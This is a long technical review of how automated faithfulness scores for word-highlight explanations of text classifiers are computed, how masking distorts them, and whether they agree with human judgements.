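A program can try all 720 possible orders of the words in a six-word review, but twenty words can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search to estimate the limits for longer texts.

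As a simpler baseline, DeYoung and colleagues give every token a random importance score, calculate the same measures and average the results over ten runs. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and a sufficiency of 0.122, while random scores had 0.034 and 0.122, so by these measures attention was barely better than chance. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human rationales, a surrogate method called LIME had a sufficiency of 0.389 (lower is better). This is worse than the 0.097 that attention achieved on film reviews, but better than the 0.487 that random scores had on e-SNLI. Attention had 0.583 on e-SNLI, which is worse than chance.

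### Subtracting what the model outputs for an empty text

A comparison with random words can't show whether the model needed any words at all. Carton and colleagues found this problem with a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. One harmless comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", has an empty rationale because there is no attack to highlight. The empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.971 on their reversed scale, where 1 is perfect, because the classifier predicts "no attack" by default, even when it receives no text.

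They therefore measure how far the full text raises the model's confidence above its level for an empty input, and call this the null difference. Both scores become shares of it:

normalised sufficiency = [f(y | R alone) − f(y | empty)] / [f(y | x) − f(y | empty)]

normalised comprehensiveness = [f(y | x) − f(y | x without R)] / [f(y | x) − f(y | empty)]

Carton and colleagues limit both results to the range from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The empty rationale now correctly scores 0 for sufficiency.

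The correction becomes unstable when the null difference is small. For the harmless comment, the null difference is 0.029, so a change of 0.01 in the model's confidence would move a normalised score by about a third of the scale. The correction can also give an explanation too high a score. If the classifier in the "solemn words" example gave an empty review a 0.89 probability of being positive, the null difference would be about 0.10. The top three words have a comprehensiveness of 0.274, which is higher than that, so they would get the maximum score of 1 even though masking them never changed the label.

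### Score retention and the win rate

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) combines the empty input with random words in a method designed for large language models. The method keeps the rationale and removes or replaces everything else. Its measure, score retention, has the same formula as Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency but is not limited to the range from 0 to 1. For a model that follows instructions, the "empty" input is the usual instruction with no text to classify.

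Their worked example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model labels positive with a score of 0.78. The rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted the score is 0.72, and with an empty input it is 0.50. So

score retention = (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.22 / 0.28 ≈ 0.79

The two words preserve about 79% of what the full text adds to the model's default. The program then calculates retention in the same way for 50 random sets of words, each the same size as the rationale. The win rate is the share of these sets that the rationale beats, which in this example is 46 of 50, or 92%.

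Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and "anti-faithful" below 50%, where random words tend to do better. They normally keep the top 20% of tokens and test 500 texts from each dataset. The win rate stays stable when the null difference is small, because dividing every set's result by the same small positive number doesn't change which set does better.

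A win rate of 92% on one text is weaker evidence than it sounds. Basu and Chakraborty also calculate a p-value, the probability of doing this well by luck:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (50 + 1)

With four such sets, p is 5/51, or about 0.10. A rationale would have to beat at least 49 of the 50 sets to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is nearly impossible on very short texts. The example has five words, so only ten pairs are possible, and one of them is the rationale itself. If the program can draw any of the ten, it will pick the rationale about five times in 50, and those ties don't count as wins. A win rate of 92% is therefore about as high as even the best pair is likely to reach. The test is more informative on longer texts and when results cover many texts.

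Basu and Chakraborty also score the same rationale after replacing the words outside it with words from other texts instead of deleting them. Score retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. They label this result "weakly faithful", although 68% counts as faithful by their own cut-offs. They recommend reporting at least two removal methods and treating any gap between the scores as uncertainty about the explanation.

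### The assumptions behind the numbers

Giving each word its own score makes sense if words contribute separately to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and say they don't necessarily endorse it. Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and score retention don't rely on this assumption when someone supplies a complete rationale, because they keep or remove all its words together. They do rely on it when a program builds the rationale from the highest-scoring single words. AOPC and the flip-based score also rely on it, because they use a ranking of single words.

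A poor result can come from the step that turns accurate word scores into a rationale. Shanklin and colleagues demonstrate this with a four-feature model. Removing its features one at a time lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. These leave-one-out scores are exactly right, and they rank features 1 and 2 highest. But that pair has a sufficiency of 0.95 and a comprehensiveness of 0.70, both worse than for features 2 and 3 or features 3 and 4.

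All the scores also assume that the model gives sensible outputs on partial text. Sufficiency often leaves only a few words, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) warns that this may produce out-of-distribution inputs. AOPC and the flip-based score run the model on a series of partial texts. In the example above, removing "The" and "and" raises the classifier's confidence from 0.717 back to 0.948, which is hard to explain by the importance of those words. Normalising by the empty input adds the most extreme case, a text with no words, and assumes that the model's output for it is a neutral baseline.

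Comparing a rationale with random words helps because both are damaged in the same way. But random words are usually scattered, so a rationale that happens to be a phrase may score better partly because it still reads like ordinary language.

The flip-based score also assumes that removing the important words should change the label. This is reasonable for a positive film review that loses its words of praise. But Crothers and colleagues point out that an inoffensive comment will almost certainly stay inoffensive no matter how many words are removed.

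None of these calculations uses human judgement. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which compares ways of evaluating hate speech classifiers, lists comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures that need no human rationales. They don't need the correct label either, because they are calculated for the label the model predicted. The closest any of them comes to using human input is DeYoung and colleagues' cut-off, the average length of human rationales, which determines only how many words to remove.

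A rationale can therefore get an excellent score without making sense to a reader. Input reduction cut the question about Tesla and Astor's money down to the word "did", which has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, better than the full question's score of zero.

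## How masking distorts faithfulness scores

The word "did" gets an excellent sufficiency score because the score depends only on what the model outputs for a question with nearly all its words missing. Almost every automated faithfulness score uses the model's outputs for texts with missing words. If the model responds erratically to gaps and mask symbols, the score combines those responses with any real effect of the missing words. This distortion can reverse a comparison. Most methods for reducing it train a model on masked texts, which changes the model.

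### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Crothers and colleagues calculated fidelity, which reflects how many words a program has to mask before the label changes, for eight classifiers. Each of four datasets had one BERT classifier and one RoBERTa classifier. (RoBERTa is a later version of BERT with a better training procedure.)

| Dataset | Model | F1 score | Fidelity | Label never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
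| Film reviews | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% |
| Wikipedia comments | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% |
| Other online comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0% |
| Other online comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5% |
| Tweets on climate change | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0% |

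The two classifiers that separate toxic Wikipedia comments from harmless ones are about equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is 30.4 and RoBERTa's is 11.8. RoBERTa kept its label on 86% of the comments no matter how many words the program masked, and each of these comments scores zero. For the overall average to be 11.8, the other 14% must have averaged about 84, which means their labels changed after the program had masked only about 16% of the words on average. BERT changed its label on 91% of the comments, but on average only after the program had masked about two thirds of the words.

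About 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic, so RoBERTa's unchanged label was correct. If the comments that Crothers and colleagues scored had the same mix, BERT must have labeled about nine in ten harmless comments toxic once they contained enough mask symbols. In that case, BERT's higher score comes largely from mistakes RoBERTa didn't make. Yoo and Qi had earlier found that RoBERTa scored lower than BERT and suggested it might be less interpretable, but a gap like this one isn't evidence of that.

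Crothers and colleagues compare masking to an adversarial attack, a small change to a text that leaves its correct label the same but makes a classifier change its prediction. In one of their examples, a BERT classifier labels a headline beginning "venezuela prepares for chavez recall vote" as world news. An attacker can change the label to business news by replacing "vote" with "election", and masking "vote" has the same effect. The headline is still about world news in both cases, so a classifier that kept that label would be better, but it would have lower fidelity.

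Training classifiers to resist such attacks also changed their fidelity scores unpredictably. BERT's score on the other online comments rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on which of four attack methods produced the extra training texts. On film reviews, the same four kinds of training hardly changed BERT's score.

### How far masking moves a text

To find out why models react so differently, Crothers and colleagues examined how masking changes each model's representation of a text. They represented each text as a list of 768 numbers by averaging the second-to-last layer's outputs for its words. They then averaged these lists over a dataset to find its centre, and measured how far masked texts lie from that centre.

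On all four datasets, masking more words moved the texts further from the originals. It also made them more alike, since more of each text consisted of the same symbol. The film reviews in the sample average only 12 tokens, and masking two was enough to put a review far outside the region that ordinary reviews occupy. The Wikipedia comments average 97 tokens, so masking a couple made little difference, but changing the label usually requires masking far more. Wikipedia comments moved less inside RoBERTa than inside BERT, which may be why RoBERTa's label so rarely changed.

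This is good evidence that masked texts are out-of-distribution inputs. The link to the erratic labels is an inference, because Crothers and colleagues do not show that a text's label changes when its representation crosses some boundary. Part of the evidence also comes from a two-dimensional map of the 768-dimensional representations, and such maps can distort distances.

They conclude that researchers can use these scores to compare explanations of one model, but not to compare models, because each model has its own oddities in how it treats mask symbols. The advice is sensible, but these oddities may still skew comparisons within one model. Two explanations pick different words, so masking them creates different strange texts.

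### Outputs that the data never shaped

The usual objection to masking scores is that the model's confidence may fall because the masked text is strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection too weak. They argue that for a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the output to change. Asking what the model would have done if masked texts were familiar means asking about a different model with different training.

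Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. If a text is unlike any in training, the model has learned nothing from that data about how to handle it, and its output depends heavily on other factors, including the random seed and the developers' choices of starting model and training settings. Hase and colleagues call the resulting scores "socially misaligned", borrowing Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

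In their example, developers train a BERT model to rate the sentiment of single words and then mask each word to find its importance. The masked text is always a lone mask symbol, which never appeared in training. Suppose the model gives "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it happens to give the mask symbol 0.90, "wonderful" has an importance of 0.05. If a model from another training run gives the symbol 0.30, the importance is 0.65, although both models may have learned exactly the same thing about "wonderful".

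The example is extreme because none of the text remains. When most words remain, the model's training still constrains its output, so the size of the effect has to be measured. Crothers and colleagues cite one such measurement by Zafar and colleagues, who found that models with the same design and similar accuracy could get very different faithfulness scores when their training started from different random values.

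Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removing words matters. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, SNLI and the film-review sentences of SST-2, then removed random words in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the words with a mask symbol or blocked the model's attention to them. Deleting the words, as input reduction does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Replacing the words' embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using mask symbols did.

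The fifth method averages the model's output over plausible replacement words, and its accuracy was regularly more than ten points below that of the best method. This is surprising because text with plausible replacements looks the most natural. But accuracy is only a rough guide to how strange a text is to a model, since replacement words may lower it by adding misleading content even when the text reads well.

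### Higher scores for the same explanations

A model can treat masked texts differently from real ones by accident, but someone can also build one to do so deliberately. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) wrapped an ordinary classifier in a system that recognises whether an input is a complete text, a rationale alone or a text without its rationale. The system passes complete texts to the classifier as usual, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. For the other two, it returns whatever confidence gives the best faithfulness score. The title refers to the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

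The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews, where higher is supposed to be better. The F1 score of the predictions was 92.4 throughout.

| Explanation | Ordinary classifier | Inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With inflation, randomly chosen words score higher than any real explanation does without it. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.63. Sufficiency improved less, by 0.05 on film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. It had little room to improve on film reviews because the ordinary classifier was already 85.8% confident, on average, when given only the rationale.

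On real reviews, the altered system and the ordinary classifier give the same predictions with the same explanations, yet their scores differ by up to 0.71. The scores could be defended as correct descriptions of the altered system, since its confidence does collapse when the rationale is removed, but this happens only on texts that nobody writes. Hsia and colleagues show that a high score can come entirely from how a model treats masked text, which its developers control. They do not suggest that ordinary scores are secretly inflated, but their result is another reason not to rank models by these scores.

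### When the removal method reverses the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets. They built rationales from attention weights and from gradients, deleted or replaced the other words, and calculated each rationale's win rate against random words.

On e-SNLI, attention-based rationales for Llama-3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, while gradient-based rationales stayed at about 83% with both. The two explanation methods therefore look about equally good under deletion, but gradients lead by about 40 points under replacement. Comparing explanations on a single model, which Crothers and colleagues allow, can give opposite answers under different removal methods.

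That gap is the largest in the study. On short texts, the median gap for attention-based rationales was only 1.7 points. Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate of 55% as the minimum for positive evidence, and switching the removal method moved five of 28 attention-based results across that threshold. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts, but replacement usually did on long film reviews, where Llama-3.2's win rate was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it more than replacing the same words.

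With deletion, explanations had win rates below 50% against random words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method, so the random words tended to do better. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. For a review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", Llama-3.1's gradients ranked the word "a" highest, and the rationale beat none of the random sets. Six of the 18 win rates are within three percentage points of 50%, and because ties count against the explanation, some of those may be no worse than chance.

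An explanation can get a good raw score even when the words it selects matter no more than random ones, because removing almost anything damages a text. Basu and Chakraborty also compared raw scores with win rates, which measure how often the selected parts beat random ones, on reasoning that language models had written. They removed whole steps instead of words. The two scores led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of those the raw score was favourable but the win rate was not. On commonsense questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw comprehensiveness score of 0.95, although its selected steps beat random ones only 19% of the time.

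Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting scores from at least two removal methods. This leaves the model unchanged, so the scores describe the model that people use. Testing 50 random sets takes about 50 times as much computation as a single score. This took around 15 minutes per dataset on one graphics card for the models they tested, but they have not tried it on word highlights for models of 70 billion parameters or more.

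Reporting scores from several masking methods shows how uncertain a score is, but not which method to believe. On film reviews, GPT-2's attention-based rationales had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and about 13% with mask symbols. Basu and Chakraborty exclude mask symbols for this kind of language model because the symbols lead to degenerate outputs, so someone still has to judge which methods are acceptable. They treat agreement between deletion and replacement as strong evidence, and both methods did give a win rate of zero in four cases where gradients had picked a meaningless word. But four cases are few, and two methods that both create unnatural texts could agree and still be wrong.

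### Retraining on masked texts

Another approach is to make masked texts familiar by training new models on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced this for image classifiers in 2019 under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and calculate importance scores for the words in every training and test text.
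2. Mask the top 10% of words in each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on, and compare the results with those of classifiers trained with equally many random words masked.

If the scores picked out important words, new classifiers trained with those words masked should perform worse than ones trained with random words masked. All the classifiers trained on texts with the same share of mask symbols, so unfamiliar symbols no longer explain the difference.

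ROAR can make a faithful explanation look worthless when a text contains the same evidence twice. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" still leaves "liked". The original classifier may have relied only on "great", so a faithful explanation would highlight only that word. But the retrained classifier can learn to use "liked" and perform just as well. Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculate the importance scores after each round of retraining and use the new scores to mask the next 10%. This version, Recursive ROAR, would mask "liked" soon after "great". On an artificial task with 16 features, four of which carried the same useful information, Recursive ROAR, unlike ROAR, removed the features in the ideal order.

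On the scale used to summarise the results, 0% means no better than masking random words, and 100% means that performance falls at once to the level reached with every word masked. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa but −13.9% for an LSTM, an older type of network. On a set of artificial reading puzzles, the same method scored −27.9% for RoBERTa. No explanation method was best for every model and task, so a good result in one setting is a poor guide to another.

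Retraining takes a lot of computation. Testing one explanation method on one dataset, with ten levels of masking and five random seeds, requires training about 50 models. That rules out explanation methods that are slow to calculate for a whole dataset, and Madsen and colleagues say retraining would be difficult for large language models. The results also describe how an explanation method tends to perform for a type of model, not whether it is faithful to one particular model, so they are of little help to someone who has to check a classifier already in use.

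The masks can also reveal the label. If an explanation method finds that "bad" points to a negative review, the program masks "bad" in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones. A new classifier can then learn that a visible "bad" means the review is positive. This raises the classifier's performance and makes the explanation look less faithful than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage cannot make a poor explanation look good.

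### Training a model to expect gaps

Developers can avoid repeated retraining by including masked texts when they first train the classifier. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random, and give it the same label as the original. They call this counterfactual training. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods.

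Faithfulness scores often became worse. LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 52.0 to 36.3 percentage points. On SNLI, the best sufficiency score from any method rose from −1.7 to 14.2 points, where lower is better. Hase and colleagues explain that words whose removal sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the resulting texts are unfamiliar to the model. They warn against preferring ordinary models just because their explanations score higher.

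Some of the fall in comprehensiveness may occur simply because a model that has learned to make predictions from half a text can use other evidence when the rationale is removed. Its confidence then drops less, even if the explanation is good. A similar robustness caused RoBERTa's low fidelity on harmless comments.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) developed the idea further and added a check on whether it had worked. The procedure has three stages.

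In the first, masked fine-tuning, they train RoBERTa on a task with half of each batch of texts left complete. In each of the other texts, they mask a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%. Fragments that contain no evidence appear with many different labels, so the model should learn to base its predictions for them on how common each label is. Feng and colleagues' entropy penalty also reduces the model's certainty about fragments, but does so directly.

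The second stage tests whether masked texts are now familiar to the model. A program records the distribution of the model's activations on randomly masked validation texts. It then masks the test texts in the order an explanation gives and calculates how unusual the activations are compared with that distribution. The program combines the results into one p-value for the whole test set and classifies the masked texts as out-of-distribution if the p-value is below 0.05.

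In the third stage, they mask the top 10% of words, recalculate the importance scores, mask another 10% and continue until no words are left. As in Recursive ROAR, they compare the model's performance at each step with its performance after random masking. But they never retrain it, so the scores describe the same model that will be deployed.

Across 16 datasets, masked fine-tuning did not lower performance on complete texts. With every word masked, ordinary models did worse than a rule that always picks the most common label, a clear sign of erratic behaviour. Models with masked fine-tuning roughly matched the rule, and only they consistently passed the in-distribution test. Passing does not prove that the texts are familiar to the model, because a statistical test can miss a real difference. The test can also give false positives, as it did for a few datasets at 100% masking, where the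 models performed as they should.

The training takes about twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa failed to learn two sets of artificial puzzles in up to three of five attempts. More seriously, developers must choose this training in advance, so it can't help anyone assess a finished model without changing it. It also requires a model that already has a mask symbol, as BERT and RoBERTa do but most current language models do not.

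Madsen and colleagues also claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, but the evidence is weaker. Plain gradients scored 40.4% on SST-2, compared with 26.1% under Recursive ROAR, but the two figures come from different models, and label leakage lowers the second. They did not compare directly with ordinary models because, they explain, masking scores for those models would be invalid.

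### Fine-tuning a copy for the evaluation

If the original model must stay unchanged, researchers can adjust a copy. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the copy on texts with random words removed, up to a fixed share of each text. To score an explanation, they remove many different random selections of the highlighted words, never more than that share of the text at once, and measure how often the copy still gives the correct label. They then do the same with words that the explanation did not highlight. Because of the limit, the copy never classifies a text with a larger share of words missing than the fine-tuning texts had.

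One trained copy of the model works for every explanation method, so this approach takes far less compute than ROAR. The training masks don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak the label the way ROAR's masks can.

Zheng and colleagues tested the scores by replacing more and more of one set of explanations with noise. A good score should rank the resulting versions from least to most noisy. On one set of images, an ordinary masking score and ROAR ranked them almost backwards when the program removed the most important parts first, while F-Fidelity mostly got the order right. On two text datasets, SST-2 and BoolQ, the ordinary score's ranking was nearly perfect, and F-Fidelity did no better. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text models often work well when words are missing, and they recommend simpler scores for many text tasks.

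This result is compatible with the evidence of severe distortion because the test was easy. It compares versions of the same explanation that differ greatly in quality, uses the same model throughout, and averages over many texts. Ordinary scores can pass it and still fail to rank two models, distinguish two reasonable explanation methods or describe a single text accurately. Before choosing a score, it is worth measuring how quickly a model loses accuracy as random words are removed, as Zheng and colleagues suggest.

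F-Fidelity needs a separate round of fine-tuning for each model and dataset, which Basu and Chakraborty estimate takes hours. They also object that it evaluates the fine-tuned model, which has adapted to missing words, instead of the one in use. An explanation could be faithful to one of these models but not the other.

Training on masked text doesn't protect a score from manipulation either. EVAL-X, an earlier method, trains a separate model on randomly masked texts and measures how well that model predicts the label from rationales alone. Its designers wanted to catch rationales that merely encode the label, like the commas and full stops in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Hsia and colleagues show that two simple ways of encoding the label can achieve the best possible EVAL-X scores.

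### Searching for the highest score

If a score measured the quality of an explanation, researchers could search for the explanation that maximises it. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why anyone should then use other methods. Their program uses beam search to build a ranking one word at a time, keeping the 100 best unfinished rankings at each step. It tries to maximise averaged comprehensiveness minus averaged sufficiency. The table shows the results for a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences averaging 19 words.

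| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Zhou and Shah consider the risk that the search exploits oddities of the model instead of finding the words it normally relies on. They report no strong evidence of this, and the search also did well on average on scores it had not optimised, though those scores also come from removing words. Their program deletes words from the input to an ordinary classifier, and they leave the problem of out-of-distribution inputs to others.

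Madsen and colleagues address that problem by running the search on models with masked fine-tuning. On SST-2, the search scored 187.3%, compared with 40.4% for plain gradients, although 100% was meant to be the maximum. Scores can exceed 100% because the search distinguishes words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. If a program masks the praise in a favourable review and leaves the complaints, the model will switch to the opposite label and perform worse than it does with no words at all. Part of the high score therefore reflects how well a ranking pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Such a ranking is useful for finding words on either side, but that is different from showing which words the prediction needed.

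Hase and colleagues search for sets of words instead of ranking words. They start from ten random sets, try small changes, and keep a change only if the score improves, with a limit of about 1,000 model runs per explanation. Their search was the only method they tested that consistently beat choosing the best of many random sets. On articles about medical trials, the passages it selected made the model 20.8 points more confident than the full article did. Counterfactual training, which uses masked text, barely changed this, leaving a gain of 20.3 points. As with the SQuAD question reduced to "did", a fragment made the model more confident than the full text, though these selections were easier to interpret because the question stayed whole.

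None of these scores measures whether readers can make sense of the words a search selects. Madsen and colleagues did not test this and describe usefulness to people as a separate question that requires human experiments. Zhou and Shah print two highlighted sentences, including "A worthy tribute to a great humanitarian", and judge that the highlights look reasonable and would probably help people because the emotional words stand out. This is their own impression, and it concerns highlights inside complete sentences on a task where single words often reveal the answer.

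There is reason to expect worse results on other tasks, because a search for high sufficiency has nearly the same goal as input reduction, and readers did badly with the words that input reduction left. A direct test would show people equal numbers of words chosen by the search, by leave-one-out scores and at random, and have them predict the model's output for edited versions of the text. Comparing models with and without masked fine-tuning would also show whether that fine-tuning makes a model's explanations clearer to people.

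## Whether human judgements and faithfulness scores agree

Experiments with readers are slow and expensive, while a program can calculate faithfulness scores for thousands of highlights. If highlights with good scores also tended to make sense to people, the scores could replace some of those experiments. Studies comparing the scores with human judgements have had conflicting results, partly because some compare individual highlights while others compare whole explanation methods or models.

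### Scores for the words people mark

Carton and colleagues calculated the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of human rationales from six datasets, as if a program had chosen the words. The datasets were full film reviews, short excerpts from film reviews (SST), Wikipedia comments, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. They trained logistic regression, random forest, LSTM and RoBERTa models on each dataset.

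RoBERTa was the most accurate model on all six datasets, but on five of them, human rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests (the sufficiency scale is reversed, so higher is better). The rationales' comprehensiveness was 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa and far lower for the simpler models.

Both results could arise because RoBERTa's confidence moves more when words disappear. Some invented numbers show how:

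| Model | Confidence, full text | Human words only | Without human words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Accurate | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

The words people marked matter much more to the accurate model, but their sufficiency score is lower because that model's confidence was higher to begin with and could fall further. Carton and colleagues' result is therefore poor evidence that better models rely less on the words people mark. They themselves warn against comparing unnormalised scores across models.

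Their examples show several ways a human rationale can get a bad score. Sometimes the annotator made a mistake. One annotator, checking the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, marked a rationale that omits the album's title, and its sufficiency is 0.005. Another marked only one of two insults in an abusive comment. That rationale has perfect sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the model still makes the same prediction from the other insult when the marked one is removed.

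In other cases the score is at fault, as with the harmless comment whose empty rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient.

It can be hard to tell a fault in the model from a fault in the score. In one e-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" in the hypothesis, and the annotator marked "sits" and "laying" as the rationale. Most readers would see the conflict, but the rationale's sufficiency is only 0.002. Carton and colleagues blame the model in their text for not having learned that the two words conflict, but they list the same case in their table of examples as a failure of the metric.

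The comprehensiveness of 0.999 shows that the model's confidence falls almost to zero without these words, so its prediction depends on them. It is unclear why the words alone are not enough for it to predict a contradiction. The model may not have learned that sitting and laying down conflict, or it may be unable to handle a text as strange as "sits laying". Testing it on "A man sits" and "The man is laying down" would help to decide. If it predicts a contradiction from these short but ordinary sentences, the strange text was the problem.

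Carton and colleagues also tested how properties of the rationales affect the scores, by removing random words from each rationale and recalculating both scores as it shrank. When a rationale repeats the same evidence, sufficiency should fall slowly because the remaining words are still enough, while comprehensiveness should fall fast because the model can keep its prediction if even one repeated word is outside the rationale. When the words depend on one another, the pattern should reverse. Rationales for film reviews and Wikipedia comments looked repetitive, while those for e-SNLI and MultiRC looked interdependent.

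### Human rationales that correct the model

A human rationale supports the correct label, so its sufficiency score can fall when it corrects a mistake that the model made on the full text. On MultiRC, RoBERTa was more accurate when Carton and colleagues gave it only the human rationales, even though the rationales' average sufficiency was just 0.85. On SST, average sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell.

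*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) gives an example from MultiRC in which Susan calls her five friends about a birthday party. A model that reads the whole passage rejects "5" as the number of people she called, but accepts it when it sees only the words people marked. The paper also gives figures for BERT that show how often this happens.

Across the dataset, BERT's accuracy rose from 68% on full passages to 74% on human rationales. Of the 26% of rationales that led to a wrong answer, 27% had full passages that BERT answered correctly. Using rationales therefore turned about 7% of all answers from right to wrong and about 13% from wrong to right. Sufficiency penalises the rationale for all of these changes, roughly one prediction in five, including the corrections.

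These figures also depend on how the model handles missing words. When Carton, Kanoria and Tan replaced the words outside the rationales with mask symbols instead of deleting them, accuracy was lower on all three datasets. After they trained BERT on rationales as well as full texts, masking and deletion gave nearly the same accuracy. For e-SNLI it was close to 100%, but they suspect that the choice of marked words reveals the label, since annotators had different instructions for different labels. They therefore treat accuracy without this training as an underestimate of what the rationales contain and accuracy with it as an overestimate.

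### No detectable correlation between single examples

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether the highlights that overlap most with human rationales are also the most faithful. For each e-SNLI example, they highlighted the 20% of tokens that attention or gradients ranked highest. They measured overlap as the number of words in both the highlight and the human rationale, divided by the number in at least one of them. They compared this overlap with the highlight's win rate against random words.

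They used GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B, with 351 to 493 examples for each combination of model and method. The correlation *r* is 1 if overlap and win rate rise together in a straight line, and 0 if there is no linear trend. The six correlations ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, and none differed significantly from zero.

With about 400 examples, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. The largest correlation was 0.033, from 370 examples, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.13. The results still rule out a strong relationship between these two measures on these models, and overlap would be useless for picking out the models' faithful highlights.

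These results are weaker evidence of whether faithful highlights make sense to people, because nobody looked at the highlights. Overlap is also a coarse measure on short texts. If a highlight has four words and the human rationale has five, only five overlap scores are possible, from 0 to 0.8.

The models may be a bigger problem. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests of different prompts, GPT-2 labelled 31% to 34% of e-SNLI examples correctly, about the same as guessing among the three labels. Their correlations for GPT-2 cover 462 and 493 of the 500 examples, so GPT-2 must have got most of them wrong. For those examples, the human rationale justifies the correct label, while the win rate concerns the words behind GPT-2's wrong label, so a correlation near zero is unsurprising even if both measures work well.

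Mistral-7B may have the same weakness. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, tested a version that also scored 31% on e-SNLI before they trained it on the task. Masking every word of the input changed none of its labels.

### Comparisons between explanation methods

Most studies that find human judgements and faithfulness scores compatible compare explanation methods by their average scores. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) is especially useful because it compared single explanations as well as methods, and used live readers. Crowd workers saw film reviews or newsgroup posts with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed what a small neural network had predicted, even if its prediction was wrong. Five workers judged each explanation, giving 15,300 judgements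 in total.

The table compares their accuracy with the average share of words that had to be removed before the classifier's label changed. A lower share is better. The number after LIME is how many altered copies of each text LIME used to fit its simple model.

| Highlighting method | Posts, words deleted | Posts, readers' accuracy | Reviews, words deleted | Reviews, readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
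| Random words | 88.8% | 0.616 | 68.4% | 0.522 |
| LIME, 500 | 53.3% | 0.740 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| LIME, 5,000 | 25.9% | 0.761 | 6.6% | 0.851 |
| Leave-one-out | 26.6% | 0.744 | 6.4% | 0.868 |
| Gradients | 22.3% | 0.790 | 6.4% | 0.851 |

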